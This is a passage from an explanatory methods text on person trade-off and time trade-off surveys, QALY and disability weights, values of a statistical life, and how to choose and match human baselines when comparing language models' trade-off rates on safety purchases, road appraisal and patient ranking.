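
Nord had already run this check on values from a rating scale, on which respondents mark how good a state is between the worst and best imaginable health. In six groups, the median number of mild cures was consistently much larger than the ratings implied, which means respondents gave severely ill patients far more priority than one would expect from their own ratings.

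The 1992 study added comparisons with saving lives. Respondents in Norway and Australia imagined they were members of Parliament who could fund one of two hospital units. One unit would save ten people a year from dying and return them to full health. The other would cure people of a chronic illness, and respondents said how many cures would make the two units equally valuable. If the answer is N, the value of living with the illness is 1 − 10/N. In all eight comparisons, these values were higher than the rating-scale values for the same health states, so respondents wanted more cures per life saved than the ratings implied.

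The ratings implied that surprisingly few cures would be as good as saving ten lives. One mild health state had an average rating-scale value of 0.65, which implies that curing about 29 people of it would be as good as saving ten lives. A respondent who requires 100 cures values the state at 0.9.

Only about 28% of the people contacted in Norway and 27% in Australia gave usable answers or returned the form, and the Australian sample was made up of students and nurses. The larger problem is that the study compared person trade-offs with ratings. Someone who rates a state at 65 out of 100 may not mean that a year in it is worth 65% of a healthy year. The gap between the two may therefore come partly from the rating scale and partly from concern for the worst off.

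A more recent Norwegian study, *Is There a General Preference for the Worse Off*, separates a preference for helping the worse off from a belief that they gain more. It first used the time trade-off to find out how each of 606 people valued various health states, then asked them to choose between groups of patients. One group started in worse health and gained less, and the other started in better health and gained more. If the average person puts the sicker group's gain at 0.2 and the other group's at 0.3, choosing the sicker group looks like priority for the worse off. But someone who puts the sicker group's gain at 0.4 may choose it simply because they think it gains more. When the study accounted for each person's own values, the preference for the worse off was weaker than previous research had suggested.

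OHE reports that, when asked about end-of-life care, many people would rather improve patients' quality of life than extend their lives, so public support for helping the severely ill doesn't always mean support for prolonging life.

### Disability weights

Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez, who led the Global Burden of Disease study, used the person trade-off on a much larger scale to estimate disability weights. These run opposite to QALY weights, from 0 for full health to 1 for death, so a QALY weight of 0.8 corresponds to a disability weight of 0.2.

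Their procedure, as *The burden of disease and injury in the United States 1996* reports, applied the full person trade-off to 22 indicator conditions and had two versions, PTO1 and PTO2. In PTO1, participants compared prolonging the lives of healthy people with prolonging the lives of people who have the condition. In PTO2, they compared prolonging the lives of healthy people with curing the condition. If d is the disability weight and 1,000 healthy people are on one side, the equal numbers on the other side are

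PTO1: n = 1,000 / (1 − d)

PTO2: n = 1,000 / d

With d = 0.2, saving 1,000 healthy people counts the same as saving 1,250 people with the condition or curing 5,000 people of it. Participants whose two answers implied different weights had to revise them until both gave the same weight. The weights therefore result from much reflection and adjustment, and many participants' first reactions may have been different.

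The respondents in the 1996 study were also unusual. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, a panel of ten health experts evaluated 483 health states. Critics objected to letting so small a group decide, and later rounds drew on more than 60,000 members of the public. The researchers also changed the main question. According to *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015*, respondents read about two people with different health problems and said which one was healthier. The resulting weights measure how healthy a person seems, and give no direct evidence about whom respondents would treat or save.

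### Why time and person trade-offs disagree

The disagreement is clearest for conditions that people can live with for decades. Suppose someone gives paraplegia a time trade-off value of 0.8 and wants to maximise QALYs. They would consider saving the lives of 125 people with paraplegia equal to saving 100 people without a disability (100/0.8), and preventing 500 cases of paraplegia equal to saving 100 lives (100/0.2). But *Trading people versus trading time* cites earlier surveys in which the public valued saving people with and without paraplegia almost equally, which implies a first figure close to 100 rather than 125.

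To find out why, the researchers asked 64 Americans to think aloud while answering person trade-off and time trade-off questions. One group of 22 compared two life-saving treatments, one for previously healthy patients and one for patients with paraplegia. In this group, 68% raised equality, discrimination or another principle that conflicts with maximising QALYs while answering the person trade-off. Only one person (5%) did so during the time trade-off. Participants raised such principles less often when the choice involved curing an illness.

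Respondents can therefore give both answers sincerely. They may think that paraplegia makes life worse and still believe that a paraplegic person has as strong a claim to be saved as anyone else. A time trade-off task can't measure the second belief because nobody in the task goes without treatment.

### Saving people of different ages

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked Americans by telephone to choose between two equally costly medical programmes. One would save 200 people from diseases that kill 20-year-olds, and the other would save a larger or smaller number from diseases that kill 60-year-olds. For some respondents, the question used 40-year-olds instead of 20-year-olds. Each person then answered a second question with a different number of 60-year-olds, chosen to make the rejected programme more attractive.

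86% of respondents chose to save the 20-year-olds when the second programme would save 600 people aged 60, even though the two programmes would have added about the same number of life years. The share fell to 56% when the second programme would save 1,000 older people, 48% at 2,000 and 40% at 6,000. The median respondent therefore switched at between five and ten 60-year-olds for each 20-year-old. The paper gives this number as seven in one place and eight in another. Respondents' own age made no difference to the rate.

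Respondents treated 20-year-olds and 40-year-olds almost alike, although 40-year-olds have far fewer years left. In a separate poll in Washington, D.C., the median respondent judged saving eleven 60-year-olds equal to saving one 30-year-old. Using both surveys, the researchers estimated that the public most wants to save people aged about 28, perhaps because many people that age are raising children. But the figure for 30-year-olds comes from different respondents, which could explain part of the peak.

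A much larger study found a weaker preference for the young. *Public preferences for saving lives versus life-years* (Parra-Mujica, Roope and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 14,000 people in 12 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants imagined a life-saving vaccine that could go either to a 55-year-old with about 30 years left or to one or more 75-year-olds with about ten years each. Around two-thirds chose the 55-year-old over a single 75-year-old. On average, participants judged saving about two and a half 75-year-olds equal to saving one 55-year-old, whereas it would take three to save the same number of life years. The researchers also described the results in *Would you save more lives or more years of life?*, published by Gavi, the international vaccine alliance.

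| Study | Choice | Rate if only life years counted | Rate from the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropper and colleagues | 60-year-olds for one 20-year-old | 3 | 7 or 8 |
| Cropper and colleagues | 60-year-olds for one 40-year-old | 2 | 7 |
| Parra-Mujica and colleagues | 75-year-olds for one 55-year-old | 3 | About 2.5 |

The American respondents favoured the young by more than life years would justify, and participants in the 12 countries favoured them by slightly less than life years would justify. The ages compared may explain this difference, since a 55-year-old has already had most of the things that a 20-year-old would miss by dying. The studies also differ in date, country and wording, so it isn't possible to say how much each factor contributed. Neither rate can be used as a general measure of how much people favour the young.

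Employment changed the international results as much as age did. When both people had the same employment status, participants valued one 55-year-old as much as just over two 75-year-olds. When only the 55-year-old worked, that number rose above three. When only the 75-year-old worked, many participants preferred to save the older person. A question that gives only two ages may therefore also measure views about employment, because respondents can assume that a 55-year-old has a job and a 75-year-old doesn't.

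Cropper and colleagues also asked about saving lives at different times. The median respondent thought saving one person today was equal to saving about two people five years from now, six in 25 years or 44 in 100 years. Among those who always chose to save lives today, 23% in the surveys with short delays and 31% in those with long delays said they did so because better technology would save the later people anyway. These respondents answered a different question from the one asked, because the survey had fixed how many people each programme would save.

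### Extreme answers

A time trade-off value can't fall below −1 or rise above 1, but a person trade-off has no upper limit. A handful of huge answers can therefore take over an average. Suppose that nine people say how many cures of a chronic illness would equal saving ten lives, and answer 10, 20, 30, 50, 100, 100, 200, 1,000 and 1,000,000. (These answers are invented.) The result depends on how a researcher summarises them:

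| Summary | Cures equal to ten lives | Value of living with the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 100 | 0.90 |
| Mean answer | 111,279 | 0.9999 |
| Mean of the nine people's separate values | None | 0.75 |

The mean answer makes the illness look almost as good as full health only because of one person's answer. That person may have meant only that no number of cures could make up for ten deaths. Averaging the nine separate values limits the effect of the highest answer but gives more weight to the low ones. Nord and colleagues used medians because very high numbers may have no meaning as quantities.

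Real data can be just as skewed. In the American survey on age, 40% of respondents chose 200 people aged 20 over 6,000 aged 60, which is a rate of 30 to 1. Even if every other respondent had put no value on the younger group, the mean would be about 12. The true mean must be higher, but the survey can't show by how much, because 6,000 was the largest number of older people it offered. The median of seven or eight would be the same however high those 40% would have set their rates.

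Medians still need many respondents to be precise. *The Person-trade-off Approach to Valuing Health Care Programs* (Nord, 1995) reviews Nord's earlier studies and concludes that the method needs fairly large groups to keep random error acceptable. For example, in his 1992 study, the median respondent in Norway wanted fewer cures of the milder of two illnesses than of the more severe one, which makes no sense. The researchers suspected that the descriptions were too complicated and repeated the survey with simpler ones.

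### Starting numbers, wording and consistency

Interviewers can unintentionally influence the number a respondent gives. If an interviewer starts at 100 cures and raises the number until the respondent accepts, the answer tends to differ from the one the same respondent would give if the interviewer started high and came down. *Trading people versus trading time* avoided this by letting respondents name any number. If a respondent couldn't name one, the interviewer started with an upper limit of 6 billion, roughly the world's population at the time, and worked inwards from both ends.

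Answers also depend on whether people name a number or pick a group. Respondents who write down equal numbers of men and women may still mostly pick the women when they have to choose which group to help. An open question lets people express a belief in equality, but being forced to choose brings out small preferences that they might not endorse as a principle. Some changes in presentation have no such effect. Nord and colleagues gave half of their Australian respondents the same health problems in a different order and found similar answers.

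Rates from separate questions should also be consistent with each other. If one cure of illness A equals ten cures of illness B, and one cure of B equals five cures of illness C, then one cure of A should equal 50 cures of C. Person trade-off answers often fail this check. Respondents may be reluctant to name a number as large as 50, or may consider each pair of patients separately.

Paraplegia shows how large the inconsistency can be. Someone who says that saving 100 people with paraplegia equals saving 100 people without it implies that life with paraplegia has a health weight of 1. Curing it would then be worth nothing, and no number of cures could equal saving one life. Hardly anyone believes this. The respondent applies a principle of equal treatment when comparing the two groups, but thinks about the benefit to patients when comparing cures with lives saved. No single health weight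 can represent both answers, and a researcher who asks only one of the questions won't discover the problem.

### Refusal to trade

Some people reject the task. One participant in *Trading people versus trading time* called the person trade-off questions "disgusting" and compared them to asking whether a parent loves the child with big ears or the child with small ears more. Another insisted that the options could never be equal. The researchers left both out of the analysis. Nord and colleagues likewise dropped 28 Australian answers of zero because they found them hard to interpret. Published rates therefore come from people who were willing to trade.

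Insisting on equality is much more common than refusing to answer. *Which factors should be included in triage?*, a British survey about scarce treatment in a pandemic, found that about 40% of respondents would toss a coin between patients with different types or degrees of disability in three scenarios. In the same researchers' earlier survey on newborn babies, about 20% chose a coin toss. A survey without that option forces these people to choose, and their answers look like preferences between patients.

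People may also hold on to a principle after learning its consequences. In *Who cares about cost?* (Nord, 1995), most respondents did not want the cost of a treatment to be a major factor in setting priorities. They kept that view even after hearing that this policy would reduce the number of people who could get treatment, and their own chance of treatment if they fell ill. Nord and his co-authors argue that this position isn't irrational. An economist could describe it as an extremely high switch point, but the respondents may not think that the total number treated should decide the matter.

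### The money value of a QALY

Economists can ask people directly what they would pay for better health. To take an invented example, suppose a respondent would pay £2,000 for a treatment that raises their health from 0.9 to 1 for one year, a gain of 0.1 QALYs. The implied value is £2,000/0.1 = £20,000 per QALY. If the same person would pay £2,500 for a gain of 0.2 QALYs, the value falls to £12,500 per QALY. As with small risks of death, a survey value therefore means little unless the reader also knows the size of the gain.

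Health services also use a price per QALY, but for a different purpose. In England, NICE long treated £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY as the usual limit. In December 2025, the British government announced a rise to between £25,000 and £35,000. A treatment that costs £20,000 more than the existing one and adds 0.8 QALYs comes to £25,000 per QALY, at the bottom of the new range.

The NICE range is a rule for spending a limited budget. Money spent on a new drug can't pay for other patients' care, so the range depends partly on how much health the same money could buy elsewhere. The range doesn't measure what patients would pay for an extra year of healthy life or follow public opinion about who should get a QALY. As Peasgood, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Health Gains to Children and Adolescents More Important Than Health Gains to Adults?*, health agencies often value QALYs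 equally for everyone, although surveys suggest that the public may value them differently depending on the recipient's age.

Dividing a VSL by the years a person has left gives a much higher figure. With a VSL of $10 million and 40 years left, each year comes to $250,000. At $1.30 to the pound, that is more than five times the top of the NICE range. The calculation also depends on several choices:

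- If the person's health over the 40 years averages 0.8, those years contain 32 QALYs, and the value per QALY rises to $312,500.
- If later years count for 3% less each year, the 40 years are worth about 23 years today, and the value per year rises to about $433,000.
- If the person has only 20 years left and the VSL stays the same, each year comes to $500,000.

The main difficulty, as the last calculation shows, is that a single VSL for all ages values a 60-year-old's life the same as a 20-year-old's, while a fixed price per year values the younger life about three times as much. The median American in the telephone survey valued the younger life seven or eight times as much. The people whose choices are used to estimate a VSL also don't have to consider what a health service could do for someone else with the same money.

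In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026) asked 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries how many years in poverty they would accept to live one year longer. The mean and median answers were both no more than about two years. This method avoids putting a price on a year of life, but the rate depends on what respondents imagine poverty to be like.

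## Choosing which human figure to compare with

A researcher can ask a language model what it would choose, what someone else should choose, or what people in general would choose. A human figure that suits one of these questions may be wrong for the others, so it helps to establish which question the model is answering before deciding which people to compare it with.

### Preference, advice and prediction

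In an invented example, a car's optional safety system costs $900 and lowers the driver's risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, which works out to $9 million per death prevented. A model might answer that it would choose the system, that a particular family should not buy it, and that 30% of buyers will. These answers are consistent, because the family may have better uses for $900 and many buyers may ignore so small a risk.

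*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models scenarios in which someone sees a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative commit a crime, and asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or "Do you report it?" All six models nearly always answered that reporting was right, but predicted that people would do it much less often, especially when the culprit was close to them. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, answered that it is right to report a best friend for burglary, but that people don't. The models' own decisions were closer to what they judged right than to what they predicted people would do.

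Comparing the models' own decisions with real human behaviour could therefore reveal a large gap even if the models could predict that behaviour exactly. The study can't show whether they can, because its human check used only four annotators and 80 scenarios.

A model's own preference may also depend on who is asking. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rated the same acts as more or less wrong depending on which of twenty roles the conversation implied the user had. Results from two small models may not hold for others, but they are a good reason to vary the user's role before treating a trade-off rate as the model's own.

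### Who benefits, who pays and who judges

Health economists face the same ambiguity when they survey people. Tsuchiya and Watson (2017), in *Re-Thinking 'The Different Perspectives That can be Used When Eliciting Preferences in Health'*, separate the person who uses a treatment, the person who pays for it and the person who assesses its value. Respondents can have one or more of these roles, which gives five kinds of preference:

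| Kind of preference | The respondent's part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Uses, pays and assesses | What would you pay for your own treatment? |
| Non-use | Pays and assesses | What would you pay to cure strangers of an illness you will never get? |
| Proxy | Only assesses | What would these patients pay for their own treatment? |
| Social | Assesses on the public's behalf, and is one of those who pay | What should the health service spend on these patients? |
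| Socially inclusive personal | Assesses, and is one of those who use and pay | What should everyone pay for a treatment that you or others may need? |

The value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from people who spend their own money to protect themselves. A model doesn't need treatment or pay for it and can only assess it, so the model's own preferences have no exact counterpart in the VSL. The closest human equivalent is someone who has to decide impartially for others. If a model is predicting what patients would pay, it is doing a proxy task, and the right comparison is with what those patients would actually pay.

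The respondent's role can change the figure a great deal. *Willingness to pay for health gains* cites a study in which the value of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) varied between €52,000 and €83,000 depending on whether the respondent was among those who would benefit.

Whether people are choosing for themselves or for society matters less for some goods than for others. Wickramasekera, Ta and colleagues (2025), in *Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences*, asked 1,020 British adults which of two life situations they would want for themselves, and another 3,009 which one policy makers should try to bring about for a group of people. The two samples put similar money values on physical health, mental health, loneliness and neighbourhood safety, but not on employment and housing. For example, the first sample ranked being retired above caring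 for a sick relative, while the second ranked it below.

This suggests that a personal figure can sometimes be used instead of a social one to judge how bad a health problem is. It can't be used to decide whom to treat, because the researchers deliberately described two possible futures for one group, so that nobody in the survey gained at anyone else's expense. Dolan, Olsen and colleagues (2002), in *An inquiry into the different perspectives that can be used*, argue that the right perspective depends on ethical considerations and on the policy the answers will inform.

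### What people say and what they do

The usual argument for asking the public is that they pay for health care through taxes and may need it one day, as *Is "end of life" a special case?* points out. Surveys also let researchers ask people and a model nearly the same questions, including questions about choices that people don't face in markets, such as which of two strangers to save.

The same paper warns that surveys usually describe a choice by a few features, which may then get more weight than they would in a fuller description. According to *A new method for valuing health*, health surveys also require people to imagine, in very little time, living for years with problems they have probably never had, and some simplify the task by attending to only part of the description.

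Market behaviour avoids the problem of hypothetical answers, since people who buy a safer car really give up the money. But they may not know how much safer the car is, and what they pay depends on what they can afford. Market data also mostly show how people protect themselves and their families. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol* accepts willingness to pay as a measure of individual benefit but considers it less suitable for decisions about publicly funded care.

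### Official values and panels

The main advantage of an official value is that someone is accountable for it. It is also public, an agency applies it to real decisions, and a model that works for the agency should know it. However, it may rest on decades-old studies, as the US Environmental Protection Agency's VSL does, or reflect a limited budget, as does the amount the English health service will pay for a QALY.

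Official bodies also disagree about whose values to use. NICE recommends health values from the general public, whereas its Swedish counterpart prefers values from people who have the condition (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020, *Whom should we ask?*).

In deliberating panels, people discuss their reasons before they give a value, which is meant to improve on quick survey answers. In a pilot study, *Reasoning in the valuation of health‐related quality of life*, participants justified their scores from a public point of view and considered, among other things, how much independence a health problem leaves a person. They did not agree on a set of values, so the study provides reasons to compare with a model's reasons, but no number. Panels are also usually small, and a confident speaker may sway the rest.

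### The user's own preferences and ethical standards

When a model decides for one person, that person's own rate is an obvious candidate for the baseline, but it is hard to estimate. A model may have only a few past choices to go on, and Reusens and colleagues found that three examples of a user choosing the more expensive hotel room could push a model's willingness to pay far above any human figure. The user's preferences also carry less authority when other people bear the consequences. For example, a hospital manager's preference for younger patients does not give a model a reason to favor them too.

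An ethical standard such as equal weight for every life doesn't depend on people's preferences, but equality can mean several things. Suppose a hospital can save either one 20-year-old with 60 years left or two 70-year-olds with 15 years each. If every life counts equally, it should save the two older patients. If every year of life counts equally, it should save the younger one, because 60 years is more than the older patients' combined 30. If every person should have an equal chance, it should toss a coin. None of these rules gives a rate in dollars, so we can't use them to judge whether $10 million is too much to spend on preventing a death.

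### A household that wants to buy a safety system

The family considering the $900 car safety system would both use it and pay for it, so the model should try to apply the family's own rate. A model that gives every family the same answer will be wrong for some of them. For example, a family that would pay at most $400 to cut the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 has a VSL of $4 million and should refuse, while a family that would pay up to $1,200 has a VSL of $12 million and should buy.

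If the model knows nothing about the family's preferences, the next best baseline comes from households with similar incomes that face a similar risk. Studies of consumer purchases are the most similar, but the OECD found that they give much lower VSLs than wage studies, so a careful comparison would show both. The median suits this comparison because the model is advising one household, and a few people with very high values would pull up the mean. The comparison should also include the spread, which shows how many households would want different advice.

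A model's answer can look wrong because the human figure comes from a different population than the user in the prompt. Reusens and colleagues took their human figures from a study of hotel guests. Business travellers in that study would pay an extra HK$906 a night for a harbour view, and leisure travellers would pay HK$726. They used the leisure figure as the reference for a student who wants to travel as cheaply as possible. Most leisure travellers aren't students on a tight budget, so a lower figure from the model may be good advice. Their business traveller has an employer who pays for everything, which removes the usual reason to save money. The business figure is therefore a fair comparison only if the hotel guests' employers paid too.

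Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, argue that an adviser should meet a stricter standard than a survey respondent. Using a published survey about cleaner rivers, they had six models advise a four-person household on whether to vote for each policy, at taxes from $20 to $3,000 a year. One policy delivered everything another did and more. A respondent who would pay less for the better policy may just have struggled with the task, but an adviser who recommends paying less has made a mistake.

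Some researchers test whether a model's advice responds sensibly to a policy's cost, how much the policy delivers and the household's income. They consider agreement with human answers a weak substitute for these tests, because those answers are themselves uncertain and a model could reason well without reproducing them.

The tests can't show whether the amounts are reasonable, as Alexander and Kling acknowledge. A model passes the test of scope whether it recommends that the household pay $1 for the smaller improvement and $2 for the larger, or $10,000 and $20,000. A human figure is still useful for judging the level, and the newest models recommended several times what people would pay. For the car safety system, the model's rate is worth comparing with the family's own, or with that of similar households, only if its advice passes the consistency tests.

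### A government that has to appraise a road scheme

A model that appraises a road scheme for the US Department of Transportation should use the department's VSL of $14.2 million. If the scheme costs $12 million per death prevented and the model rejects it on cost alone, the model has failed to apply that figure. The OECD's lower VSL for the United States might support the rejection, but the model's task was to follow the department's rules.

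If the government asks how much it ought to spend on preventing a death, the model's rate instead needs comparing with the preferences of the people who use the roads and pay for them. The choice between the mean and the median can then decide the result. *What is the Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of 'Average' Preferences* (Devlin, Shah and Buckingham, 2017) cites a 1985 British survey in which one question gave a mean VSL of £1.43 million and a median of £500,000.

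For example, a scheme might lower the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. At those values, they would be willing to pay £14.30 each on average, but half would pay no more than £5. If the scheme costs £1 million, or £10 each, its total value of £1.43 million exceeds its cost, but most people pay more than it is worth to them.

According to the paper reporting the survey, using the mean would let a minority with very high values drag along "an unwilling majority". Taxes couldn't compensate that majority, because it would be virtually impossible to tell who holds the high values. The paper suggests that using the median might be worth some loss of efficiency "in the interests of democracy". Devlin and colleagues conclude that the choice is an ethical one that data alone can't settle.

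For a road scheme, the mean is the better main baseline because cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's willingness to pay, and that total is the mean multiplied by the number of people. The median is worth reporting alongside it because a model's rate may lie between the two and match neither, which readers can't see if only one is given.

The kind of risk should match too. Tsuchiya and Watson describe 1,000 people with a 5% rate of future illness. Each person might have a separate 5% risk, in which case about 50 fall ill, or there might be a 5% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number is 50 either way, but people may judge the two situations differently. Most road crashes resemble the separate risks, while a tunnel that might collapse on everyone inside is closer to the shared one, so a baseline from ordinary crashes may be a poor match for a question about the tunnel.

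### A hospital that has to rank patients

When a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, the better baseline is the public's choices between patients, taken from person trade-offs or from surveys in which respondents choose which of two described patients should be treated. A VSL is irrelevant because the choice doesn't involve money, and a time trade-off doesn't fit because nobody in it goes without treatment.

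In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used data of this kind. They gave models the same pairs of patients that human respondents had seen in earlier studies. Each patient was described by details such as age, drinking habits and number of dependants. They compared how often a model picked the majority's choice, how its answers were distributed, and how often it chose to toss a coin where the survey allowed it.

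The distribution matters because people disagree. Across 14 of these pairs, about 17% of human answers went against the majority's choice. If 60% of the public would treat patient A and 40% patient B, a model that always picks A matches the majority but doesn't reflect the 40% who disagree.

The model need not pick B four times in ten. A hospital has good reason to treat identical cases identically, and a patient could fairly complain if the outcome depended on which run of the model the doctor saw. A better response would describe the case as contested, or recommend a lottery where many people would want one. The comparison should therefore include how the model describes the disagreement to the doctor, as well as how often it picks each patient.

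In some cases the public has no switch point to compare with. Many participants in *Trading people versus trading time* believed that everyone with severe shortness of breath should be cured before anyone with moderate leg pain. "If you can't breathe you can't breathe," one of them said. A model that also refuses to trade one condition against the other may match these people better than one that gives a number.

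If the hospital has its own allocation rules, the model should follow them, and any gap between its choices and public opinion then comes from the rules. Otherwise, the best baseline is the full distribution of choices among the public the hospital serves, including decisions to toss a coin. The data that Dickerson and colleagues used come mainly from rich Western populations, so they would be a weak guide for a hospital elsewhere.

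### When agreement with people is a fault

The main objection to any human baseline is that human rates reflect what people can afford, whom they favour and what they misunderstand, so a model that matches those rates may have copied people's faults.

Ability to pay is the clearest example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that residents of a rich town have a VSL of $15 million, residents of a poor town have a VSL of $5 million, and an $8 million crash barrier would prevent one death in either town. A model that matches human rates would recommend the barrier only in the rich town. Critics object that this treats the lives of the poor as worth less.

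Defenders reply that a VSL measures what people would give up for safety, and that poor people have other urgent needs. If the poor town pays for its own barrier, its residents would have to spend $8 million under a uniform VSL of $10 million on something they value at $5 million, leaving them less for rent and food. This reply is strong when the residents pay. If the national government pays, the town saves nothing by going without one, so its low VSL is not a reason to refuse it a barrier.

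The same reasoning applies between countries. The OECD's method gives Luxembourg a VSL about 80 times Tanzania's. A Tanzanian ministry can reasonably use the lower figure for its own budget, but an international charity that used both would value preventing one death in Luxembourg as much as preventing about 80 in Tanzania. Even a consistency test can be unsuitable for some tasks. Alexander and Kling expect willingness to pay to rise with income, which makes sense for advice to a household. The same pattern would be a fault in a service that follows the British principle of "equal access for equal needs regardless of ability to pay", as Wickramasekera and colleagues describe it.

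The disability objection to QALYs concerns patients whose health can't be fully restored. If life with paraplegia has a weight of 0.8, keeping someone with paraplegia alive for ten years gains 8 QALYs, compared with 10 for someone without a disability. A model that ranks patients by QALYs will save the person without a disability first, although the person with paraplegia may want to live just as much.

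Some reply that the weight is too low because it comes from people who have never had the condition. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* cites a meta-analysis in which patients valued their own state more highly than the public valued a hypothetical one. The literature that Helgesson and colleagues reviewed offers several reasons, including that people adapt in ways outsiders don't foresee. For example, a cyclist who becomes paraplegic may take up wheelchair sport. Supporters of public values answer that taxpayers fund the service and that patients have an interest in the result. They also argue that adaptation can distort a patient's rating, since someone may be content only because they have stopped wanting what they can no longer have.

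Using patients' ratings doesn't remove the problem either. If they raise the weight from 0.8 to 0.95, the gain from saving the person with paraplegia rises to 9.5 QALYs, but the gain from curing paraplegia for ten years falls from 2 QALYs to 0.5. Ranking disabled people more fairly in life-saving decisions therefore makes treatment for their disability look less worthwhile. A more limited defence of QALYs is to use them to compare treatments for the same patients, and to use a principle of equal claims when choosing whom to save.

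Prejudice is harder to identify, because a fair reason and an unfair one can lead to the same choice. Tsuchiya, Dolan and Shaw, in *Measuring people's preferences regarding ageism in health*, distinguish three grounds for favouring the young: they may gain more health, they may be more productive, or they may not yet have had a fair share of life. Someone could accept the fair-share argument but consider the productivity argument discriminatory. A survey that records only which patient people choose can't show why they chose that patient, so a model's agreement with it could be reassuring or troubling.

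Researchers who compare models with people usually answer the objection by making a weaker claim about the human figure. Reusens and colleagues use it to describe how large a model's trade-offs are, and don't treat a difference from it as an error. Dickerson and colleagues likewise call their study "diagnostic rather than prescriptive".

This is a sound defence, but it is easy to forget when writing up results. Reusens and colleagues also write that the models "overvalued" access to the hotel's club, which makes sense only if the human value is the right one. A purely descriptive comparison can't show that a model should change without a further argument, for example that the model acts for these people and should respect their preferences, or that its advice is inconsistent.

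The objection is weakest for predictions. A model predicting how the public would rank patients should reproduce the public's prejudices and mistakes, because the prediction would be wrong without them.

The table applies these arguments to the tasks that researchers most often set.

| The model's task | Baseline | Population | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what it would choose for others | Social preferences from surveys, used only as a description | The public in the country that the question concerns | Distribution |
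| Advise a household on a safety purchase | The household's own rate, or else VSLs from purchases, wages and surveys, after tests of consistency | Households with a similar income and risk | The household's own figure, or else the median and spread |
| Appraise a road scheme under existing rules | The agency's official VSL | The population that the agency serves | The official figure |
| Advise a government on how much to spend on road safety | VSLs from surveys and observed behaviour | The people who use the roads and pay for them | Mean, with the median beside it |
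| Rank patients for a scarce treatment | The hospital's rules if it has them, or else the public's choices between patients, checked against an ethical standard | The public that the hospital serves | Distribution, including coin tosses |
| Predict what people would choose | What those people really choose | The people in the prediction | Distribution |

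## Asking the same question and computing the gap

The **comparison ratio** is the model's trade-off rate divided by the human baseline in the same units. A ratio of 1 means agreement, and 2 means that the model gives up twice as much as people do. Small differences between the question given to the model and the one given to people can push the ratio far from 1 even when the underlying preferences are identical, so most of the work is in matching the questions before calculating the ratio.

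### Copying a human survey

The safest method is to give the model a published survey word for word, because any quirk in the wording then affects both the model's answers and the human ones. Alexander and Kling did this with the survey about cleaner rivers, and Abdel Haq and colleagues did it with their pairs of life stories. Even then, something about the task usually changes. In the river survey, people voted for themselves, while the models advised a household. People who read the life stories saw six pairs in a row and clicked on the life they preferred. GPT-5.4 saw each pair in a separate conversation, was told to answer as an adult American, and replied A or B. Researchers should list such changes, since any of them might explain a gap.

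If no published survey fits, researchers can collect human answers themselves. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), 100 people completed three tasks in a browser, using the same interface as the six models tested. Each model then did 100 trials of each task. This costs more than using a published figure, but people and models see the same screen and prices.

Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, had GPT-4o rank 13 options for a car journey, taken from a 2001 survey of drivers in which arriving sooner cost more. They tested the original prices, about $6.60 for each hour saved, and a new set based on current Californian tolls, which averaged $29.10. People tend to put a higher value on their time when the options they are shown cost more per hour saved, so raising the prices does more than correct for inflation. The drivers' 2001 answers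 are therefore a doubtful baseline for GPT-4o's answers at the new prices, even after adjusting for inflation.

A survey also may not show how a model will act. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated models' preferences from 15 standard tests and from three games about shared resources. Preferences from the tests did not consistently predict choices in the games. A test of how an agent will spend a safety budget should therefore include actual spending decisions, at least in simulation.

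### Matching what can't be copied

Often the human figure is a published VSL and the model's question is new, so the researcher has to match the two by hand. In the table below, the model has exactly the same preferences as the people in the survey, so a fair comparison would give a ratio of 1. Each row introduces one mismatch and shows the ratio a researcher would report without correcting for it. The numbers are invented, except in the row on currency.

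| Feature to match | Human survey | Model's question | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk cut | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.67 |
| Certainty | A small risk of death | Certain death | 0.04 |
| Beneficiaries | Adults, for themselves | Parents, for their children | 2 |
| Payer | One person | A household of three, counted as one person | 3 |
| Income | $75,000 a year | $150,000 a year | 2 |
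| Currency year | 2005 dollars | 2022 dollars | 1.5 |
| Time span | One payment | Five yearly payments, of which only one is counted | 0.2 |

The first row uses the earlier example of respondents who would pay little more for a larger risk cut, so their VSL is $10 million for the smaller cut and $6 million for the larger. Asking the model about the same cut as the survey keeps this difference out of the comparison, and also asking about a second cut allows a scope test.

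The second row compares a VSL of $12 million with $500,000, the most the same person could pay to escape certain death because it is everything they own. The wording of a prompt can make this mistake hard to see. "The programme will save one life" and "the programme will lower everyone's risk, which should mean one death fewer" imply the same expected number of deaths prevented, but only the second describes a statistical life.

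The row on beneficiaries is based on the assumption that parents value their children's safety twice as highly as their own. The type of hazard can matter even more. The OECD cites an analysis of 19 Chinese surveys, with recommended VSLs of $2.8 million for health risks, $1.24 million for environmental risks and $0.4 million for transport risks. If a model's answers about a disease matched the health figure, a researcher who used the transport figure as the baseline would wrongly conclude that the model's VSL was seven times the human one.

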